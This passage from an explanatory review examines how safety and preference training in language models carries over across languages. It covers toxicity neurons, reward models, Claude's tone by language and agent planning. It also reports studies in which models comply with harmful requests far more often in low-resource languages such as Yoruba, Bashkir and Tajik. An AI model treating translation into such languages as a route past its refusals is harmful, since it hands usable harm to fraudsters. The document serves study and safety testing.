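| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The two smaller models improved more, probably because of how they were trained rather than their size. Li and colleagues adjusted all the parameters in the smaller models but, to save computing power, less than 2% of those in the four larger ones. The training also made every model's text somewhat less fluent, by an automatic measure, and made most of the larger models more repetitive.

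To find out why English training worked in other languages, they looked at individual neurons in mGPT. Part of what each layer adds to a hidden state $x$ is a sum over neurons,

$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \sigma(k_j \cdot x)$$

where $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ responds to, $v_j$ is what it adds when it responds, and $\sigma$ is a function that stays close to zero unless the match is good. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on English comments to find the direction in the hidden states that marks toxicity. They picked the 100 neurons whose $v_j$ pointed most nearly in that direction and kept the 36 that were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts.

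Some of these neurons promoted related words in several languages. One raised the probability of "propaganda" and "corrupt" along with the beginnings of similar Russian words. When Li and colleagues turned down all 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Before the English training, these neurons were active for toxic prompts in many languages, and their activity fell in all the languages afterwards.

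This is good evidence for the commenter's guess that preference training changes language-neutral circuits, at least for one behaviour in one small model. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came through these 36 neurons, because DPO also changed the rest of the model. Li and colleagues also did most of the neuron analysis only on mGPT, which is multilingual by design.

The formula also predicts where transfer should be weak. English training reduces a neuron's activation by changing how the neuron responds to English hidden states, so its activation will fall in Korean only to the extent that Korean text produces similar hidden states. Li and colleagues measured this similarity in mGPT by checking how often a sentence's hidden state was closest to that of its English translation. The correlation between this measure and the reduction in toxicity was 0.73. Toxicity fell least in Hindi,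 Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's training data, and most in languages closely related to English, such as Dutch and Spanish. With only 17 languages, it is hard to separate the effect of relatedness from that of the amount of text.

All 17 languages have at least a moderate amount of digital text, because the program that scored toxicity doesn't support languages with less. Avoiding toxicity may also transfer unusually easily. A model can do it by making certain words less likely, whereas to refuse a request it has to recognise what the user wants and switch to a different kind of reply.

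### Preferences learned in English

Most preference training aims at better replies in general. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested how far this improvement spreads across languages. They used Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that Cohere had already trained to follow instructions in 23 languages. They compared training on 50,000 English prompts with training on 50,000 prompts split equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. They also compared the training method DPO, which learns from a fixed set of paired replies, with RLOO, in which the model writes new replies during training and a reward model scores them.

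OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then judged the trained model's replies against those of the original Aya 23 on 200 translated instructions. The table shows the average results for languages not used in preference training. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Method and preference data | Wins | Losses | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | 42.9% | 40.9% | 2.0 |
| DPO, five languages | 43.3% | 39.5% | 3.8 |
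| RLOO, English only | 46.3% | 39.3% | 7.0 |
| RLOO, five languages | 54.9% | 35.5% | 19.4 |

English preferences alone helped a little in other languages, and the five-language mixture helped much more when the model practised on its own replies. It even did better in English, with 55.5% wins instead of 47.5%, despite having a fifth as many English prompts. (That comparison rests on 200 instructions, so some of the difference could be chance.)

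Some of the gain from extra languages may come from how the data was made. For each non-English prompt, one of the two replies was an English reply that Dang and colleagues had machine-translated, and this reply was rated worse 91% of the time. The model could have learned to avoid prose that sounds translated, which English pairs can't teach and which would also help in languages outside the mixture. The 19.4 points may therefore overstate how much better general preferences transfer from five languages than from one.

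A developer who wants to train on preferences in Korean also has to decide which language to train the reward model in. A reward model gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and its training raises

$$\sigma\bigl(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\bigr)$$

which, with $\sigma$ now the logistic function, is the probability it assigns to the human choice. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, trained reward models on 86,000 English examples and on machine translations of the same examples into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They tested how often each picked the better of two replies in the target language. A random choice would be right half the time.

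| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained in test language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained in English | Qwen2.5 3B, trained in test language | Qwen2.5 3B, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The English-trained reward models had the higher average every time. They also scored higher on the safety questions in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. But they were worse at ordinary chat in Chinese, by 14.0 points for Llama and 11.1 for Qwen.

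The comparison favours English because only the other languages' data was machine-translated. The largest gain was on reasoning questions, which include program code. On these, the Llama reward model trained in Chinese scored 52.6%, barely better than guessing, while the one trained in English scored 79.3%. Translation may have spoiled the Chinese examples. The results support using good English data rather than machine-translated data, but a test using preferences from Korean or Chinese speakers might have a different outcome.

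Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, that English training disturbs a model's existing representations least. They calculated how much of the variation in the model's hidden states for the same text in five languages lay along a single direction. A share near 1 would mean the model had almost stopped distinguishing between the languages. The share rose most after training in Korean and least after training in English. This complicates the idea that shared representations help transfer. Li and colleagues found more transfer where the model represented languages more similarly, but a model can presumably also merge languages so thoroughly that it loses information it needs.

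Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to train a larger Qwen model in each language. The English reward model worked about as well as the one for the target language, or better, and raised the score in Spanish by 9.3 points. An OpenAI model judged the outputs, so its weaknesses in Korean or Chinese could have affected the results. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), which included human judges, reports a similar finding for summaries and dialogue, where a reward model from a different language sometimes worked better than one from the same language.

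### The character of Claude's replies

Developers also train models to have certain character traits, such as honesty about uncertainty or willingness to disagree. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) measured whether such traits are the same in different languages. It builds on *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which listed 3,307 values that Claude's replies expressed in real conversations. A value here means a pattern in the text of the replies, such as encouragement or precision.

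Anthropic grouped these into 339 broader values and sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, about 5,000 for each combination of three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude marked each value as present or absent in each conversation. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and then identified four scales from the values that tended to occur together. Together, the scales captured 15% of the variation between conversations.

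| Scale | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or getting things done | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses varied most across languages in warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who each ask for feedback on an identical business plan. Because Claude frames its assessment differently, the two could end up with different ideas of how good the plan is.

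These differences are averages over conversations that vary a great deal. Anthropic's text gives figures for the differences between models but describes those between languages only in words. The largest gap between models was on deference and caution, where Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 0.24 towards caution. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. Users notice such a gap over many conversations, but it does little to predict any single reply.

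Using Claude to label its own replies is also a problem. Hindi has polite forms that English lacks, and a model might label them as warmth when a Hindi speaker would find them normal. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Anthropic checked for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages but couldn't rule out some remaining bias. People who write to Claude in Hindi may also want different things from those who write in Russian, in ways that the adjustments miss.

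Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, which might explain why English is at one end of three scales, but not why Claude is most candid in Dutch. Another possibility it raises is that a language's training text comes disproportionately from certain kinds of writing, such as professional documents. Some of the variation may be desirable, since a tone that is normal in Russian could seem rude in Hindi.

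An earlier and much smaller test found little difference between languages. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, Piper (2025) wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and paid translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in each language. In one question, a woman asked whether it was her fault that her husband had hit her. All three models answered no in every language and generally suggested where to get help. In every language, they also rejected the claim that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, although many people around the world would agree with it.

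There were some exceptions. When Piper asked about attending a protest, DeepSeek helped in both English and Chinese, but in Chinese it also tried to talk her out of going. ChatGPT didn't do this in Chinese, so Chinese text in general is probably not the cause, and something in how DeepSeek built its model seems more likely. When she asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT ranked good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek chose tolerance in Chinese, so Chinese culture doesn't easily explain ChatGPT's answer.

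Piper's and Anthropic's results are compatible. Piper mostly compared the positions models took, while Anthropic mostly measured their tone. A model can tell users in every language that a business plan will fail, but say so more gently in Hindi. Piper's test was also too small to detect differences in tone of the size Anthropic found between models. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 replies in each language, and she had 45 from each model.

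Piper noticed that Claude reasoned in English in the chat window before replying in the user's language. If it decides what to advise in English and chooses its tone only when writing the reply in Hindi, its positions would be similar across the two languages but its manner would differ. This would also mean that the consistency comes from applying English-language values everywhere. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, raises the related concern that Claude may reflect a particular culture's outlook because particular people wrote the principles Anthropic uses to train it. Piper is comfortable with that where she thinks the answer is right, as on girls' education.

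### Agents that plan in English

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Even if it reaches the same answer in Hindi and English, it may take different steps, and those steps determine the cost, the possible errors and what a reviewer can check. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) compared the steps of eight models on 5,776 tasks across 41 languages. The models only wrote which tool they would use next, and no tool ran, so the study covers plans rather than completed work.

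Models also vary when they do the same task twice in one language. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran everything twice and divided the agreement between languages by the agreement within a language:

$$\tilde{I} = \frac{I_{\text{cross}}}{I_{\text{within}}}$$

When the four main models always chose the most probable next token, agreement averaged 0.84 within a language and 0.61 between languages. For each model, agreement between languages was 71% to 73% of agreement within a language. This narrow range is striking because the four models came from different developers and differed widely in size. Smaller models varied much more.

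Raw agreement between a model's plans in different languages overstates its consistency. Two plans for unrelated tasks agree more than half the time, because there are only five tools and most plans are short. Mukherjee and colleagues report that correcting for chance reduces the figure to about a fifth of its raw value, which would put it near 15%. By that measure, most of what is distinctive about a model's plan in one language does not carry over to another.

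The models relied heavily on English. They wrote their reasoning almost entirely in the Latin alphabet, even for tasks in Hindi or Tamil, and translating was their most common action on five of the six sets of tasks. To test whether this reliance on English kept plans similar across languages, Mukherjee and colleagues removed the translation tool in one test and required the model to use it first in another. Removing the tool made the plans shorter, and short plans agree more easily. Measured agreement between languages rose in all four models only for this reason, so the table shows the results after matching plans by length in two ways.

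| Model | Non-English runs that normally began by translating | Change in agreement without the tool | Task sets, out of six, where removal reduced agreement | Task sets, out of six, where requiring it increased agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 84.3% | −0.023 or +0.066 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.3% | −0.051 or +0.012 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.6% | −0.043 or −0.035 | 4 | 5 |
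| Sarvam-M | 42.8% | +0.002 or +0.006 | 1 | 5 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that removing the pivot lowers agreement in the three models that use it most. The overall figures clearly support this only for Gemma. For Qwen and Llama, whether agreement falls or rises depends on how one matches the lengths, and the evidence for a fall comes from four of the six sets of tasks. The results for requiring translation are more persuasive, because the researchers had predicted them for two of the models before testing. As they expected, requiring translation helped most consistently in the models that had translated least.

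The agents still planned in English after the tool was removed. Gemma searched and calculated more, while Qwen and Llama summarised more, and a summary can also turn the task into English. Mukherjee and colleagues then told Gemma and Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, to reason in the language of the task. For languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, Gemma did so in 0.79% of runs and Sarvam-M in 0.08%, so the experiment couldn't show what the agents would do without English reasoning. A stronger method might, since Saji and colleagues kept their models reasoning in another language by supplying the opening words of the reasoning as well as an instruction.

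The way researchers extract the plans can also create false differences. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B often named its next tool in an ordinary sentence rather than in the required format, so the extraction program found no plan in 76.4% of the model's runs. The model's measured accuracy rose 26-fold after the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, but its accuracy on the runs the program could read barely changed. A test like this could therefore understate a model's ability in languages where it breaks the format more often.

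Differences between an agent's plans in English and in other languages matter for safety even when the answers agree. Companies write an agent's tool permissions and audit rules around the steps they expect it to take, often based on tests in English. An agent working from Hindi may add a translation step that never appeared in those tests. If it mistranslates an instruction during that step, every later step can look correct to a reviewer who checks only the English text.

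## How well refusals hold in other languages

When a model's refusals carry over only partly from English, a fraudster who fails in English may succeed in another language. This is more serious than the slightly worse assistant users get when tone or helpfulness carries over only partly. Researchers first showed in 2023 that refusals often fail in low-resource languages. Most of the later measurements come from small open models, while Anthropic tests the refusals of its much stronger models in seven widely spoken languages. The two sets of results look contradictory, partly because the tests measure different things.

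### How researchers measure a refusal

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the usual method to test refusals in English and 13 other languages. They used Google Translate to translate harmful requests from existing English test sets, gave the translated requests to a model, and translated its replies back into English. A second program, WildGuard, then judged whether each reply was a refusal. The compliance rate is the share of requests that the model did not refuse.

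Each step can introduce errors. If the translator mishandles one verb, the earlier request for a text message that tricks a neighbour into giving away her PIN may become a request for one that reminds her to keep the PIN safe. A model that helps with the mistranslated request has behaved well, but the test records a failure. Wang and colleagues checked their translations by translating them back and comparing the results with the originals. This catches gross errors but can miss a mistake that the second translation happens to undo.

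Translating the reply into English for judging can also distort the result. Machine translation tends to produce smooth English even from clumsy text, so a judge may find an answer coherent when a native speaker would find it muddled. Translation may also turn a polite, indirect refusal into something that reads like the start of an answer.

The judge makes mistakes of its own. Suppose that a model truly complies with a share $c$ of the requests, that the judge misses a share $a$ of these, and that it mistakes a share $b$ of the refusals for compliance. The measured rate is then

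$$m = c(1-a) + (1-c)\,b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 5%, a true rate of 2% is measured as 6.8%, and a true rate of 80% as 77%. Judge errors alone could therefore produce a difference of a few points between two languages in which the model nearly always refuses, but hardly a difference of fifty points. To turn a true rate of 2% into a measured 57%, the judge would have to misclassify more than half of all refusals as compliance. Errors are probably more common in languages that machine translation handles badly, but an error rate that high would be extraordinary.

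The English sets of test requests have been public for years, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. This would make English refusals look stronger than they are for requests the model has never seen. The sets also reflect what English-speaking researchers worry about, and may leave out frauds or threats that are common elsewhere.

### Refusals, harmful answers and confused answers

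A compliance rate doesn't separate answers that would help someone do harm from confused answers that wouldn't. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), for example, defines compliance as the absence of a refusal.

In Ivanova's tests in Belarusian, the model did not refuse about 24% of the requests, but its attack success rate was 16%. In this kind of study, attack success rate usually means the share of replies that are actually harmful. About a third of the replies that weren't refusals therefore did not count as successful attacks. The proportion could well be higher in languages the model knows less well.

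Anthropic's system cards use a different measure. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports the share of harmful requests for which the reply "did not facilitate the requested harm", so a confused answer counts as a pass.

| Reply to a harmful request | Compliance rate | Anthropic's harmless response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Counts as safe | Counts as safe |
| Usable harmful answer | Counts as unsafe | Counts as unsafe |
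| Confused or irrelevant answer | Usually counts as unsafe | Counts as safe |

The first measure can therefore make a weak model look worse than it is, and the second can make it look safer than its training made it. Neither measure is wrong, but we learn little by subtracting one from the other for languages in which confused answers are common.

The distinction also shows where the risk is greatest. Let $r$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $u$ the share of its other replies that someone could use. The share of requests that produce usable harm is

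$$(1-r)\,u$$

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in English, and 95% of its other replies are usable. About 2% of harmful requests then get a usable answer. In a language the model barely knows, it might refuse only 10%, but if just 5% of its other replies are usable, only 4.5% of requests get a usable answer. The worst case is a language the model knows fairly well but where it refuses much less often than in English. If it refuses 40% of requests and 60% of its other replies are usable, 36% of requests get a usable answer.

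Progress in a language can make a model more dangerous, as these invented numbers illustrate. If a new version still refused only 10% of requests in the language the model barely knew, but was now fluent enough for 60% of its unrefused replies to be usable, the share of requests that got a usable reply would rise from 4.5% to 54%. Weak language skills are an accidental safeguard, which developers remove when they make the model more fluent.

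### Open models in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues gave 572 harmful requests in each language to three models that anyone can download. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
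| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Yoruba, which has about 47 million native speakers, is a clear outlier. Gemma did not refuse 324 of the 572 requests in Yoruba, compared with two in English. Some of these replies were surely confused, but if the proportion of harmless replies were as high as in Ivanova's Belarusian results, Gemma would still have given a harmful answer to well over a third of the requests. (The study's text gives Qwen's rate in Yoruba as 74.9%, but the 74.0% in its table is probably right, because no whole number of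 requests out of 572 comes to 74.9%.)

In most European languages, the three models refused nearly as often as in English. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 for safety in eight languages, not including Dutch or Russian, yet Llama complied with fewer than 4% of requests in either. Refusals evidently carry over to some languages without safety training in them.

Llama's results in Japanese and Korean are harder to explain by a shortage of text, because both languages have a great deal of it. Llama complied with at least a quarter of the requests in each, but with only 10.0% in Thai. Thai is one of Meta's eight languages, while Japanese and Korean are not. The other two models' rates differed much less across the three languages. This suggests that Meta's training in Thai made a difference, though a comparison of three languages can't rule out other causes, such as a judge that is less accurate on translated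 Japanese. If Meta's training is the reason, a model can be good at a language and still refuse unreliably in it.

Differences between models matter as much as differences between languages. Gemma complied less often in Korean than Qwen did in English. A compliance rate for Korean is therefore meaningless without the name of the model. A developer can also do much better than the worst of these results with a model of about the same size.

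### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so its result might have been peculiar to Yoruba. Ivanova tested this by adding three languages and using a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table includes a rating of how much data and how many tools each language has, from 0 (least) to 5 (most).

| Language | Resource rating | Native speakers | Requests not refused |
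|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 380 million | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 5.1 million | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 47 million | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 1.1 million | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 1 | 8.4 million | 92.0% |

The compliance rate rose as the rating fell, while the number of speakers made no obvious difference. Tajik has more speakers than Belarusian and almost four times the compliance rate. So the failure was not specific to Yoruba, at least in Qwen models.

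Comparing the two Qwen models gives a rough test of whether size helps. The English rate fell by about half, from 9.6% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 4.9% in the 14-billion-parameter one. The Yoruba rate fell by only about a sixth, from 74.0% to 61.5%. If that pattern held for larger models, refusals would improve in both languages, but proportionally much more slowly in Yoruba. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and their developer may have changed more than their size.

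Ivanova reviewed the translations herself, using her fluency in Russian and some background in Turkish and Farsi. She is not a native speaker of any of the three languages and says she is least confident in the Bashkir translations. Farsi is close enough to Tajik for a Farsi speaker to notice a badly wrong translation, so the 92.0% figure probably doesn't come from requests that had lost their harmful meaning. It could still include many confused replies, because a model of this size may recognise the topic of a Tajik request and write several paragraphs that no Tajik speaker would find useful.

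### A closed model in four West African languages

Results from small open models may not hold for the products that most people use. For *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google offers only as a service, in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala in January 2026. Igala has about 2 million speakers and hardly appears in the data sets researchers use to test language software. Faruna wrote the requests in each language instead of translating them from English, which avoids the first source of error in the usual method.

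| Language | Requests refused (approximate) |
|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Yoruba | 55% |
| Igbo | 50% |
| Hausa | 40% |
| Igala | 35% |

There were only 14 requests in each language, so one reply changes a rate by about 7 percentage points. A rate of 35% means about five refusals, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 13% and 65%. The ranking of the four African languages is therefore mostly guesswork. Faruna also reports that refusals weakened about equally across four categories of harm, but each category had only three or four requests.

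The gap between English and Igala is too large to be chance, but language may not fully explain it. The English requests were blunt, while most of the others placed the same intention in a cultural setting that made it less obvious. Faruna considers language the dominant factor and reports that Gemini also refused such requests at high rates in English. A better comparison would give refusal rates for close English translations of the same requests.

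His method of counting refusals probably exaggerated the gap as well. A program looked for English phrases that models typically use when they decline, and treated replies of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals. A clear refusal of 20 words or more in Yoruba would contain none of those phrases, so it would count as compliance. Faruna acknowledges this. He also documents one harmful reply in each of the four languages, so some of the failures were real, but the true refusal rates could be much higher than he reported.

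The study's summary measure has a separate problem. Faruna defines the drift from English refusal behaviour in a language $L$ as

$$1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{\text{English}}}$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate. For Igala this would be $1 - 35/90$, or 0.61. He reports 0.55, which is simply the difference between 90% and 35%, and the figures for the other three languages are plain differences too. The refusal rates themselves are unaffected, but anyone who uses the drift scores to compare models should recalculate them.

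The study still matters because Faruna tested a widely used commercial model in languages that few others have examined. It gives good reason to suspect that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused less reliably in these languages than in English, but none of its percentages can be quoted with confidence.

### Claude in seven languages

Anthropic's results for its own models look very different. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic tested it and three earlier models on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The requests covered 15 topics from its usage policy. Anthropic reports the percentage of replies that were harmless. The table below shows the percentage that were harmful, calculated by subtracting Anthropic's figures from 100.

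| Language | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Arabic | 0.13 | 0.18 | 1.81 | 1.21 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 0.34 | 2.66 | 1.61 |
| French | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.08 | 1.61 |
| Korean | 0.28 | 0.36 | 2.91 | 1.64 |
| Russian | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.96 | 1.05 |

No model gave a harmful reply to more than 3% of the requests in any language. Both Opus models gave harmful replies most often in English. Sonnet 4.5 followed the more familiar pattern and gave twice as many harmful replies in Korean as in English.

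The English result for Opus 4.6 is probably not due to chance. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.05 percentage points for all seven languages combined, which implies roughly 0.13 points for each language if the requests were evenly divided among them. One possible explanation is that the model is more cautious in some other languages, since it also refused more harmless requests in Arabic and Hindi. Another is that the grading is stricter in English.

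These tests used clear violations, and Anthropic describes them as nearly saturated, meaning that recent models score too close to 100% for the results to be very informative. Anthropic therefore generated a harder set, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests for each of 14 topics, and made the intent of the harmful ones less obvious. Opus 4.6 gave harmless replies to 99.18% of the harmful requests, but Anthropic ran the harder set only in English. A weaker grasp of a language might matter most when intent is disguised, because the model has to notice an implication as well as recognise a forbidden topic.

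Anthropic's more recent cards give less detail by language. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an overall harmless rate of 97.84%, with minimal differences among the seven languages. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic tested the same seven languages and combined the results into one figure for each way of using the model. The harmless rate was 94.67% for developers connecting directly without adding instructions, and 99.53% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic supplies instructions.

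The drop from over 99% for Opus 4.6 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1 partly reflects changes in the test, so it doesn't show that refusals became that much weaker. Anthropic has since added illegal drugs as a topic, which accounts for most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and the slightly earlier Opus 5. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add related details meant to reduce harm, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading often marked as a failure. Because the test changes between cards, the same model's score can change too. Mythos Preview's score was first reported as 97.84%, then as 95.86% in the later card for Sonnet 5.

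A combined figure can hide a low rate in one language. If the seven languages count equally, a rate of 94.67% could mean about 95% in each, or 80% in one and 97% in the other six. Nothing indicates that Fable 5.1 has such a gap, and the earlier results make one unlikely, but readers can't check this from the combined figure as they could with the earlier card.

The difference between the two ways of using Fable 5.1 is nearly 5 percentage points, several times the largest gap between languages for Opus 4.6. A company that builds a health service on Claude would normally connect to the model directly and write its own instructions. Its users' safety may depend more on those instructions than on which of the seven languages the users write in. Anthropic also ran these tests without the monitoring and other safeguards that it adds in normal use. Those safeguards may stop some requests that the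 model would answer, if they work in the user's language.

Anthropic's refusal tests cover seven languages, all of which have large amounts of digital text, while its exam results for Claude come from a test that covers 42. The refusal tests leave out Spanish, German, Portuguese and Japanese, in which refusals probably hold fairly well. They also leave out Bengali, Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, in which there is much less reason to expect that.

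Results from the open models show how much such a selection can miss. The languages Wang and colleagues tested include all of Anthropic's seven except Hindi. Gemma complied with an average of 3.3% of harmful requests in those six languages, but with 56.6% in Yoruba.

### Joint tests by governments

Governments have tried to test models in more languages and to agree on how to do so. The international network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models, ran a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

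GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes tested five categories of harm in each. Six of the ten, including Swahili and Telugu, are missing from Anthropic's list. The two lists together cover 13 languages. Neither includes Spanish or Bengali, and Swahili is the only one from sub-Saharan Africa.

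The institutes brought in language experts as well as technical ones, which matters because the other studies depend heavily on machine translation. Ivanova had to judge Bashkir through related languages and loanwords, and no other native speakers reviewed the requests Faruna wrote in four languages. A network with members in Kenya, Japan and Singapore can more easily find people who can tell a refusal from a confused answer in Swahili, Japanese or Malay.

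The exercise's main purpose, however, was to improve the tests. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the goal as advancing the science of evaluation and exploring whether and how results change with the language of the test. The exercise also dates from early 2025, before Anthropic released any of the Claude models in the table above. Later testers can use its method and broader list of languages, but its results don't show how well refusals hold in the models people use now.

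### Frontier models in untested languages

There is good evidence that Claude refuses plainly harmful requests about as reliably in six other major languages as in English. We can reasonably expect much the same in Spanish and German, where even the small open models refused nearly as often as in English. These conclusions are inferred from one developer's tests of its own models, however, and may not apply to other companies' models. Llama's results in Japanese and Korean are a reason not to assume that models are safe in every language with plenty of text.

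The evidence for languages with little text is too weak to support a percentage. The open models that failed in Yoruba and Tajik are far less capable than Claude, whose best versions now score nearly as well in Yoruba as in English on multiple-choice exams. Better understanding could help a model recognise a harmful request, but Llama's failures in Japanese and Korean suggest that understanding isn't always enough. Faruna's test has flaws, but it suggests that at least one commercial model had a real gap in 2026.

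A model's refusals need to be tested in a language even if the model gets near-perfect exam scores in it. High scores make the test more important, because any harmful answer the model gives is likely to be usable.

A first test can be small. About thirty requests are enough to tell a compliance rate of 1% from one of 50%, because a model would probably comply with none of them at 1% and with about 15 at 50%. Telling 1% from 1.5% would take thousands. Finding people who read Igala or Bashkir well enough to check the translations and judge the replies is probably harder than paying to run the requests.

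## Why refusals weaken in low-resource languages

A small open model can answer a question about savings in Swahili and still fail to refuse a Swahili request for fraud that it would refuse in English. Take the earlier request for a text message that tricks a neighbour into giving away her PIN. If the model writes the message, there are four possible explanations:

- It didn't understand the request well enough to see that the message was a trick.
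- It understood the request but didn't register it as harmful.
- It registered the harm, but the signal was too weak, or took the wrong form, to set off a refusal.
- Its safety training never covered this harm as local people would describe it.

From the outside all four look the same, because the model simply writes the message. Telling them apart takes other evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
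|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand | It can't restate the request correctly |
| It doesn't register the harm | It restates the request correctly, but its hidden states are much the same for harmful and harmless requests |
| The harm doesn't trigger a refusal | Its hidden states differ, but it answers anyway |
| Safety training missed the local form | It refuses a literal translation from English but answers the same request in local terms |

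The explanations can overlap. A model may fail to detect harm because it misinterprets part of the request, or because the local wording did not appear in its training data. The contribution of each explanation may also vary by language and model, so evidence about Tajik in one model doesn't establish what happens in Swahili in another.

### Does the model understand the request?

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had models summarise, in English, the goal of each harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters got the goal right for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. The study's other groups of models got it right for 60.1% to 94.7% of requests in those languages.

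Misunderstanding is therefore common enough in small models to explain many missing refusals. It explains harmful answers less well, because a model that hasn't understood a request can rarely give a useful reply. Yet the small models still gave harmful replies 52.7% of the time in the lower-resource languages, compared with 64.3% in English. That is more often than they could restate the goal, so the summaries may understate what a model takes from a request. (The summaries and the replies came from separate runs, so the study can't match them one to one.)

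Studying only the requests that a model can restate leaves a different and probably easier set, because the language of a request affects whether the model understands it. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tried this with Gemini, which correctly restated 70.4% of 2,693 test items, but used the result only as a secondary check.

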